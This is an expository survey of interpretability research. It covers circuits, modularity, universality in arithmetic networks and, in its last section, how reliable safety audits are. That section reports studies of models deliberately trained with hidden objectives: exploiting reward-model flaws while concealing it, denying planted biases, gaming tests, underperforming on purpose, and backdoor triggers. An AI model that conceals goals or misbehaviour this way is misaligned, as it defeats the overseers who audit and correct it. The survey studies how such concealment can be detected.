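Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. They took the strength of a connection to be the absolute value of its weight. For a division into groups *X*<sub>1</sub> to *X<sub>k</sub>*, the normalised cut is

$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

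where *W* is the total strength of the connections from group *i* to the rest of the network, and vol is the total strength of all connections at the group's neurons. Dividing the n-cut by *k* gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group. For completely separate modules this share is zero. For 12 equal groups chosen at random it is about 11/12, or 92%.

Filan and colleagues used an algorithm to find a good division into 12 groups, then did the same for copies of the network with the weights in each layer shuffled. Shuffling preserves the sizes of the weights, so any difference must come from their arrangement. Converted to shares, some of their averages are:

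| Image classifier | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 90% of weights deleted | 74% | 77% |
| The same, with neurons randomly switched off in training (dropout) | 70% | 77% |
| Small convolutional network, 90% of weights deleted | 87% | 84% |
| Inception-V3, a large convolutional network | 24.2% | 24.5% |

The fully connected networks were reliably more modular than their shuffled copies, but most of their connection strength crossed between groups. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, called trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The small convolutional networks were less modular than their shuffled copies, which refutes even the weak claim that training always makes networks more modular than chance. Inception-V3 scores as highly modular, but its shuffled copies score almost the same, probably because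 its designers built it from parallel branches.

Some of the structure does come from learning, since networks that memorised random labels were more modular than their shuffled copies, and networks that failed to learn them were not. Filan and colleagues also started some fully connected networks with weaker weights between randomly chosen groups. After they trained these networks and deleted some of the weights, the share of weight leaving a group was only 48%, with no loss of accuracy. Much more modular solutions therefore exist, but ordinary training does not find them. The n-cut depends only on weights, so a low value would not show that each group has one job.

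### The indirect object circuit

A task can have a small circuit even in a network that does not divide into modules, because the circuit's parts may also connect to the rest of the network. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known example. It studies how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Sutter and colleagues later used the same kind of task to test alignment maps.

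GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. At each step they replaced the signal from one head to another with its value from a sentence containing different names, and measured how the answer changed. They arrived at a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Pass information about the first "John" to the word after it |
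| Duplicate token heads | Signal at the second "John" that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | Give the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers (3) | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name movers (2) | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers (8) | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

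A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. The correct name's logit was higher than the other name's by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues fixed every attention head outside it at its average output over sentences with three unrelated names. The gap fell to 3.10, so the circuit had a faithfulness of 87%. They left the MLPs running, and the model could not do the task without them, so the result concerns which heads matter and does not fully explain the computation.

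There are about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> ways to choose 26 heads from 144. Even if only one set in a million could reach 87%, there would be 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> such sets, so a good score found by searching is weak evidence without a comparison. Wang and colleagues tested the heads' roles separately rather than simply searching for a high score. For example, the name movers passed a name-copying test more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

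They also compared the 26-head circuit with a simpler one that lacked the backup and negative heads. The simpler circuit's gap was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away, so faithfulness alone would have favoured the less complete explanation. They therefore added a completeness test, which requires the circuit and the model to behave alike after losing the same heads. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random heads or whole classes of heads, but the simpler one did not. When they searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, both circuits failed badly, and the 26-head circuit's gap differed from the model's by up to 3.09.

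The explanation also led to a new prediction. If the model finds the right name by rejecting the repeated one, repeating both names should cause more errors. With an added sentence about Mary, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the rate to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

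### Parts that compensate for one another

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the gap between the names fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They suspected that dropout had trained the model to work despite missing parts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They removed one attention layer at a time while the model recalled facts. When they removed a middle layer, later parts of the model restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from another attention layer contributing more, and the rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's score but lowered it less after the removal.

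In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads from several families of models and measured the effect on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed such self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between heads and from one word to the next, and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed.

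Possibly 30% of the repair after a head was removed came from the model's final normalisation step, which divides the activation by a measure of its size. Removing a head's contribution usually makes the activation smaller, so the division amplifies what remains, without any backup part being involved. If removing a head has little effect, researchers therefore can't assume that another head has replaced it or that it was unimportant.

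### Circuit scores depend on the method of removal

Removing a component means replacing its output with something else, such as zero, an average or the output from another prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the indirect object circuit with several reasonable choices. Some gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favored the correct name more strongly than the whole model did, and others gave scores below zero. Wang and colleagues had specified connections between heads but tested whole heads. When Miller and colleagues tested the connections, at the sentence positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%.

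The order of averaging also matters. Suppose the model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's gaps on the same prompts are 2 and 1. Dividing the average gaps gives a faithfulness of 73%, but averaging the two percentages gives 525%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, which hides the variation between prompts. Miller and colleagues found prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

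"Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust" argues that the task a circuit must perform depends partly on how researchers remove the heads outside it. Setting those heads' outputs to zero also destroys the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to supply it to pass the test. Replacing the outputs with their averages over similar sentences preserves this information, so the circuit only has to choose between names. A claim about a circuit is therefore incomplete until the researcher specifies what replaces the removed outputs.

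### Where a fact seems to be stored and where editing works

Researchers often support a claim that something is located in one part of a model by editing that part and observing the expected change. This is good evidence only if editing other parts would have worked less well. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this for 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject's name, then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. They then used the editing method ROME to change the weights of one MLP layer at a time so that the model would give a false answer.

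If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, editing success should rise with the location measurement. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits, the correlation between them was −0.13, and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the location measurement raised this to only 94.8%. At every layer tested except the last, edits achieved on average at least 96% of the maximum possible effect. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

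### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and answered 1 if exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly. They could read each circuit's neurons as logical operations, such as "and" and "or", in about 536 ways on average, which gave 45,543 explanations in total. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

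With only two binary inputs and some added noise, few observations can rule out an explanation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues also found the problem outside logic, with 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They don't think always choosing the smallest circuit would help, since one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a different explanation.

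These counts may overstate the disagreement because they include circuits that differ by a single connection. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a more serious case, "strong" non-uniqueness, in which two circuits both reproduce the model's performance but share few connections. Standard methods are poorly suited to finding such pairs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that these methods average each connection's importance over all examples of a task and return one circuit, without testing whether the model handles every example the same way.

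Language models also share parts between tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that Gemma 2B uses much the same circuit for subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish, which counts against the idea that each circuit serves only one task. It also cites a finding that Llama-2 7B has several parallel pathways that produce the same answer. This counts against the idea that each task has only one circuit, and it means the model may still give the answer after a single pathway is deleted.

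### Statistical tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests for a circuit. The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random example. With the circuit removed, the model's performance should be unrelated to its original performance. Every connection in the circuit should matter more than a randomly added one.

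Two circuits that programmers had built into small transformers passed all three tests, which suggests that the tests are sound. Of four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models, the best passed two tests. The indirect object circuit failed all three, and Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of its connections with little effect on its faithfulness. The first two tests assume by default that a circuit is good, so a bad circuit can pass if there are too few examples. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

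They also devised easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The indirect object circuit was more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model, so it is far from arbitrary. But they drew only 100 random circuits of each size, so the tests show that the circuit beats typical alternatives, but not that it beats the best one a search could find. A stricter comparison would run the same search on a model with shuffled weights.

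### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition gives up the assumption that a mechanism consists of whole heads or neurons. It divides the network's complete list of weights, θ, into components of the same length:

$$\theta=\sum_c \theta_c$$

If a network's weights are the sum of several components, a single weight of 5 could be 3 in one component and 2 in another, so mechanisms can share a weight and still be distinct. Requiring the components to add up to the weights rules out nothing by itself, because anyone can choose 99 arbitrary components and let the hundredth make up the difference. The hypothesis rules things out by also requiring that each component be simple and that the network need only a few of them for any one input.

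*Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, the first version, chose the components with the most influence on each input. It needed a lot of memory because every component was as large as the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) was meant to fix this. It uses much simpler components and learns to predict which ones each input needs, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains.

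*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) introduces a successor, adversarial parameter decomposition, and states that a network could not be decomposed at all unless it had distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. The method therefore assumes a form of modularity, but it will produce components whether or not the assumption is true. Researchers could test the assumption by decomposing the trained network and a copy with shuffled weights to the same accuracy. If the shuffled copy needed no more components per input, the trained network's decomposition would not be evidence of learned mechanisms.

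### Models trained to have simple circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the model instead of the method by training transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero, leaving as few as 1 in 1,000 nonzero. On 20 simple tasks, the smallest circuits that performed well were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Keeping only a task's circuit preserved performance on that task, and deleting the circuit severely reduced it.

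One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main components also have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even this circuit is not isolated.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It measures nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. One opening bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1, but two in 40 give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the complete sparse model and found that ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

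That is the best evidence that a result about a specially trained model can apply to ordinary ones, but it is indirect, since a model could fail on long lists for other reasons. The sparse models show that a transformer can do these tasks with small circuits, but their training procedure rewards small circuits, so ordinary transformers may not do the same. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained one at a time, but that this was not true of ordinary models.

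Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside "bridges" that translate activations to and from an existing ordinary model. If a circuit found in the sparse model predicts the effect of an intervention on the ordinary one, that supports a claim about the ordinary model. But because the bridge is also trained, researchers should check that it does not work equally well with a false circuit. The approach also takes a lot of compute, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

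### Overlapping circuits and claims of removal

The claim that a model uses overlapping, partly redundant circuits can fit almost any result. If the model fails at a task after some attention heads are removed, researchers can say those heads were the circuit. If nothing changes, they can say a backup took over, and if another task suffers, they can say the two tasks share parts. The claim rules something out only when researchers name the parts, the backups and the shared uses in advance, along with the prompts and the method of removal.

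For the indirect object task, researchers could predict that removing the three name movers and eight backups together eliminates the preference for the correct name, including in new kinds of sentence. The claim would fail if most of the preference survived. They could also predict that removing the induction heads makes the model worse at continuing repeated sequences, which is what such heads were first described as doing. If it did not, the claim that the two tasks share these heads would be wrong. A second faithful circuit with few parts in common would refute the claim that the 26 heads are the only mechanism, though they could still be one of several.

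A developer who reports having removed a dangerous capability implies that no remaining pathway can produce the behaviour on any prompt. Finding and deleting one circuit does not establish this. In GPT-2 small, deleting the attention heads that normally write the answer barely changed the answer. Overwriting a fact with ROME doesn't establish it either, since the edit can make a model give a false answer without showing where the true one was stored or whether it is gone.

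Even when removing a circuit makes performance collapse, the drop may not measure only what the model has lost. With one method of replacing activations, Shi and colleagues found that removing the indirect object circuit did more damage than removing every connection in the model, so the replacement values must have caused some of the damage. A capability that seems to disappear under one method of removal might therefore persist under another.

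An auditor can test a removal claim by trying to recover the capability in the edited model with new wordings, other languages and a small amount of further training. Any success refutes the claim. The auditor should also repeat the circuit search after each removal, using different groups of prompts, because a method that returns one circuit per search will miss any others.

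## Networks that learn group arithmetic: whether different models use the same algorithm

Auditors usually want to reuse a method that worked on one model, but this is safe only if different models solve a task in similar ways. The hypothesis that they do is called universality. Researchers have tested it most thoroughly on small networks that learn arithmetic, because they can try every possible input and compare rival explanations of the same weights.

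### Addition around a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so with a modulus of 12, 5 + 9 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The model was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to answer the rest. The researchers then worked out from its weights how it did the addition.

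The network places each number at an angle on a circle. On a 12-hour clock each step is 30°, so 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them using two identities:

$$\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b$$
$$\sin(a+b)=\sin a\cos b+\cos a\sin b$$

The cosine and sine are −0.87 and 0.5 for 5, and 0 and −1 for 9. The identities give 0.5 and 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60°, the angle for 2. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 60°. The right answer, 2, scores 1, only slightly more than its neighbours, 1 and 3, which score 0.87. Adding the scores from a second circle, on which each step is 150°, gives a total of 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other.

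Each step size corresponds to a frequency, and the network trained by Nanda and colleagues used five. A formula with only these frequencies explained 95% of the variance in its output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network clearly worse, but removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%.

### Strong and weak universality

The numbers used in modular addition form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into another, where every element has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group, since one shuffle followed by another is a shuffle. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined element. For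 modular addition, the matrices are rotations whose entries are the cosines and sines above, so the circle method is a special case.

A group has several basic representations, which for modular addition correspond to the frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues used this fact to distinguish two forms of universality. Under strong universality, networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they follow the same principles, but each network implements them somewhat arbitrarily.

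Chughtai and colleagues trained two kinds of network on seven groups, with four random seeds each. All the networks appeared to use the matrix algorithm, but which representations they learned, and how many, varied from seed to seed. The researchers concluded that the evidence supports weak universality and counts against the strong form.

Two similarly trained networks with different frequencies are enough to refute strong universality. Refuting weak universality requires a network whose mechanism falls outside the shared family, so how much the weak form rules out depends on how narrowly researchers define that family.

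### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that networks trained on the same addition task can use different algorithms even when they all place the numbers on circles. The method described above, which the paper calls the Clock, requires multiplying values from the two inputs, and attention can do this. When the researchers forced attention to weight all inputs equally, the network used a method they call the Pizza, which averages the two points instead.

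On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 5 and 9 is (−0.43, −0.25). Any two numbers that add up to 2 have a midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line, or the pair of opposite pizza slices, that contains the midpoint. The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other. Both 4 + 10 = 2 and 5 + 11 = 4 have their midpoints at the centre, so the network cannot distinguish them using a single circle.

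The two methods give different scores to a possible answer *c*. If *w* is the angle of one step, the scores are

$$\text{Clock: }\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)\qquad \text{Pizza: }\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Zhong and colleagues tested the formulas on a network with fixed attention, keeping one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. With only three circles kept, this network was 91.4% accurate, while a Clock network was 100% accurate. Both intact networks were 100% accurate, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

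Some networks may use neither method. In Zhong and colleagues' study, only 34% of one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of deeper ones met the strict criterion for circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nonetheless describes circular structure as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

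### Matrices or cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated Chughtai and colleagues' experiment with shuffles of five and six cards and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the simplest representation, where each matrix is a single number, and argued that the networks use cosets instead. A coset is the set of elements you get by combining every member of a smaller group inside the main one with one fixed element of the main group. For example, the 24 shuffles of five cards that move the card in position 5 to position 2 form a coset.

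Suppose a neuron tracks whether the card in position 5 ends up in position 1. The first shuffle moves this card to some position *k*, and the second moves the card in position *j* to position 1. The neuron receives 2(*k* − 3) from the first shuffle and −2(*j* − 3) from the second. These inputs cancel exactly when *j* = *k*, which is when the card reaches position 1. Twenty-five such facts, one for each pair of starting and final positions, are enough to identify any shuffle of five cards.

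If this account is right, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should lower the loss, because ReLU turns negative totals into zero, which is also the output for a real cancellation. When Stander and colleagues made this change, average loss fell from about 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. They also showed that counting shared cosets produces scores that correlate with those of the matrix algorithm, so much of the earlier evidence fitted both accounts.

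Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) narrowed the disagreement in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices rearrange a small, fixed set of vectors. For shuffles of four items, the vectors can point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and each matrix rearranges those corners.

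A neuron can measure how far a particular corner lands along some direction. Its value is then a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. The value is also the same for all shuffles that send the corner to the same place, and these shuffles form a coset, as Stander and colleagues observed.

The combined account also explains why, in Chughtai and colleagues' data, networks trained on shuffles of five items learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same dimension. Each circuit needs at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors in its set. The smallest set has 5 vectors for the common representation and 10 for the rarer one, so the circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

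### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). If researchers understand a network, they should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less computation than trying every input. The calculation has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
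2. For each input, find a lower limit on the margin by which the right answer beats every other in the idealised network.
3. Find an upper limit on how much the real network's outputs could reduce this margin.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must get these right.

If the margin is 5 and the possible reduction is 3, the answer is guaranteed. If the possible reduction is 7, the input does not count toward the guaranteed accuracy, even if the network gets it right. A false explanation can't raise the guaranteed accuracy above the true accuracy, because the third step uses the real weights. The calculation must assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves open, so a vague explanation yields a low guarantee or saves little computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to assess an explanation's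 accuracy and simplicity together.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to compose permutations of five items. Testing a network on every input took 2.20 seconds on average, and the average accuracy was 100%. They also used their own explanation of the networks to compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy, which took 0.75 seconds per network and averaged 50.4%. The minimum computed from the coset explanation was 0% for every network.

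The average guarantee was 50.4% because about half the networks had guarantees near 100% and most of the others had guarantees of 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks departed from their explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. The 55 networks without such departures had an average guarantee of 91.7%. Excluding networks after they fail resembles restricting Euler's formula to solids without holes, but researchers can check a new network for these departures before calculating its guarantee.

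A high guarantee strongly supports an explanation, but a low one is only weak evidence against it. Wu and colleagues accept that the coset account contains real observations, and that their way of turning it into a proof may have produced too low a guarantee. Positive results from interventions, in turn, were only weak evidence for the coset account. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the account could not describe, the results pointed in the same direction as before.

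The method is hard to extend to large models. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies the main obstacle as small errors with no known structure. A guarantee has to cover the case where these errors combine in the most harmful way, even if they usually cancel out.

### One abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the Clock, the Pizza and coset circuits all implement one template based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem allows addition modulo 12, for example, to be split into addition modulo 3 and addition modulo 4. The sum 5 + 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders is 2, so 5 + 9 is 2 modulo 12.

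Numbers that share a remainder form a coset. A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate cosets, which are runs of numbers reached by going around the circle in steps of a fixed size. Each frequency narrows the answer to one such run, and combining several frequencies identifies the answer.

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, when the modulus is 59, five random frequencies are enough to give the right answer a lead of at least a tenth of its score, with 90% probability. When the modulus is 5,900, nine are enough. The number of frequencies in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve. In many networks, they could also replace neurons with simple waves without reducing accuracy.

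Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the Clock and Pizza designs use representations of equivalent shape. They base this on hundreds of circuits, treating all the neurons for one representation as a group. Their claim rules out more than the claim that the designs share a template, because a consistent difference in shape would refute it.

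### What the shared template rules out

Any pattern of activity over 59 numbers can be written as a sum of waves with enough frequencies, so the claim that neurons are made of waves rules out nothing. The claim that each first-layer neuron has a single frequency is much more restrictive, because for random values even the best of the 29 possible frequencies captures only about 14% of the variance on average.

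The claim about later layers is weaker. McCracken and colleagues' theorem allows neurons there to respond to any linear combination of approximate cosets. Subtracting a run of three numbers from a run of four can leave a single number, and single numbers can be combined into any pattern, so the theorem doesn't rule out any pattern of responses. Their experiments test the narrower claim that later layers use only the frequencies found in the first layer, which the results could contradict.

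The template would be in doubt for networks with several layers or trainable input vectors if their number of frequencies grew in proportion to the modulus, or if replacing their neurons with waves at the first layer's frequencies usually destroyed accuracy. One-layer networks without trainable input vectors already use about half as many frequencies as the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why the other networks use so few.

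They also conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets. An accurate network that doesn't use them would be a counterexample, but they have not tested the groups between the simplest and the most complex. For shuffles, they rely on Stander and colleagues' account. When Wu and colleagues tested that account, it did not guarantee any level of accuracy. So even if every such network uses cosets, they may leave much of the computation unexplained.

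Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm depends on what a researcher wants to predict. The template predicts roughly how many frequencies a network will use, but predicting that a damaged network will fail on nearly opposite numbers requires knowing that it uses the Pizza.

### Comparing networks without interpreting them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without describing it. They make variants of each network by changing parts that do not contribute to the task. They check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations. The score, called congruity, is 0 if the network's own variant is always closer and 1 if it is closer only half the time.

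They calibrated the test on transformers programmed to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Congruity was high between networks running the same program, averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

They also applied the test to the indirect object task, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, models in one family also share training data and design, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. Comparing Clock and Pizza networks trained on the same data would be a better check.

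To use the test, researchers must still know which parts of a network are irrelevant. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took this information from published circuits. Researchers must also fix a level of abstraction, because any two networks that solve a task can match if the alignment maps are unrestricted.

### Applying a method to the next model

If only weak universality holds, an auditor can reuse a search procedure but not its results. An auditor who monitors the five frequencies used by Nanda and colleagues' network might find nothing at those frequencies in a network trained from another seed. Searching for the few frequencies the new network uses would be more likely to work.

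Sun and Toneva suggest that, on the indirect object task, researchers need only interpret Pythia-160M to understand Pythia-2.8B. But the comparison used 200 sentences of one kind, so the two models could still have high congruity if the larger one had an extra mechanism that none of those sentences activated.

An explanation that fits one network may not fit another, even if both were trained identically. Wu and colleagues' 100 networks had the same design and task, and all were almost perfectly accurate, but the explanation that fitted 55 of them did not fit the other 45. An auditor who had validated it on one network would have had only about a 55% chance that it applied to the next.

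## Safety audits: what a finding and an all-clear assume

A tool that works on only some models can still help an auditor find a problem, because other evidence can confirm what the tool suggests. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, investigated this using a second model that describes activations in words. Its descriptions suggested that Opus had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, sometimes before any plausible clue appeared in the prompt. The researchers later found training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language.

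The descriptions often contained false details, but the faulty training data supported the finding independently. The hypothesis that some features are readable had to hold only in this case. If the descriptions had contained nothing unusual, the researchers could not have concluded from that alone that the training data were sound. To give that all-clear, they would also have had to assume that the model represented any problem at the layer they examined, on the prompts they used and in a form the tool could read, and that they would recognise it. To measure how often these assumptions hold together, researchers plant a problem in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

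### A planted objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

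Four teams investigated without knowing the objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it. In a similar game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), conversation alone was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

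The three successful teams could search data that described the answer, so their success does not show that reading activations would have been enough. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues replaced the teams with AI agents. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the altered model's data but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the successful SAE may have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating text. Developers can search their training data, but this won't help if no document describes the objective.

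### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on a larger scale. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all 56 models not to admit to their planted behaviour, using two methods. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended each run by naming ten candidate behaviours. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right.

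| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools had another model write varied prompts for the agent, and none of them looks inside the audited model. Models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession were the easiest to audit with tools that read or change activations, which raised the average success rate on them from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Steering towards honesty hurt the audits because models admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

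Some audits failed even though the tool had worked. In one, the model wrote programs that passed specific tests without solving the problem. An SAE revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. In another case, an SAE led the agent to ask about AI policy, and the agent detected a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. An all-clear therefore depends on the investigator as well as on how the model represents the behaviour.

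Averaged over tools, success was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and never reports one in a clean model. With a 22.2% chance of finding a behaviour that exists, an unsuccessful audit lowers the probability only to

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.778}{0.1\times 0.778+0.9}\approx 8\%$$

With the best tool's 58% success rate, it would fall to about 4.5%. Repeating the audit helps less than you would expect from these averages, because the agent misses some behaviours almost every time. If the agent finds the bias against regulation in 1 run out of 16, five independent runs will all miss that bias 72% of the time.

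AuditBench does not measure how often an auditor would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and the agent must always name ten candidates, so it can never return an all-clear. Testing all-clears would require including some unaltered models and letting the agent report nothing.

### Comparing neurons before and after finetuning

In their November 2026 work, Shone and Dunlap audited models by comparing each neuron of a finetuned model (one given further training) with the same neuron in the original. They used three kinds of planted behaviour: responses to a secret trigger, broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow task, and traits that pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data. They looked for the neurons behind each behaviour and built methods for finding the behaviour from the weights.

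An auditor who compares a model's weights with those of an earlier version does not need a prompt that triggers the behaviour, so an all-clear depends on one fewer assumption. But the earlier version must lack the behaviour. If the behaviour arose in the model's original training, both versions may have it, and comparing them would reveal little.

Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

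### Tools that describe activations in words

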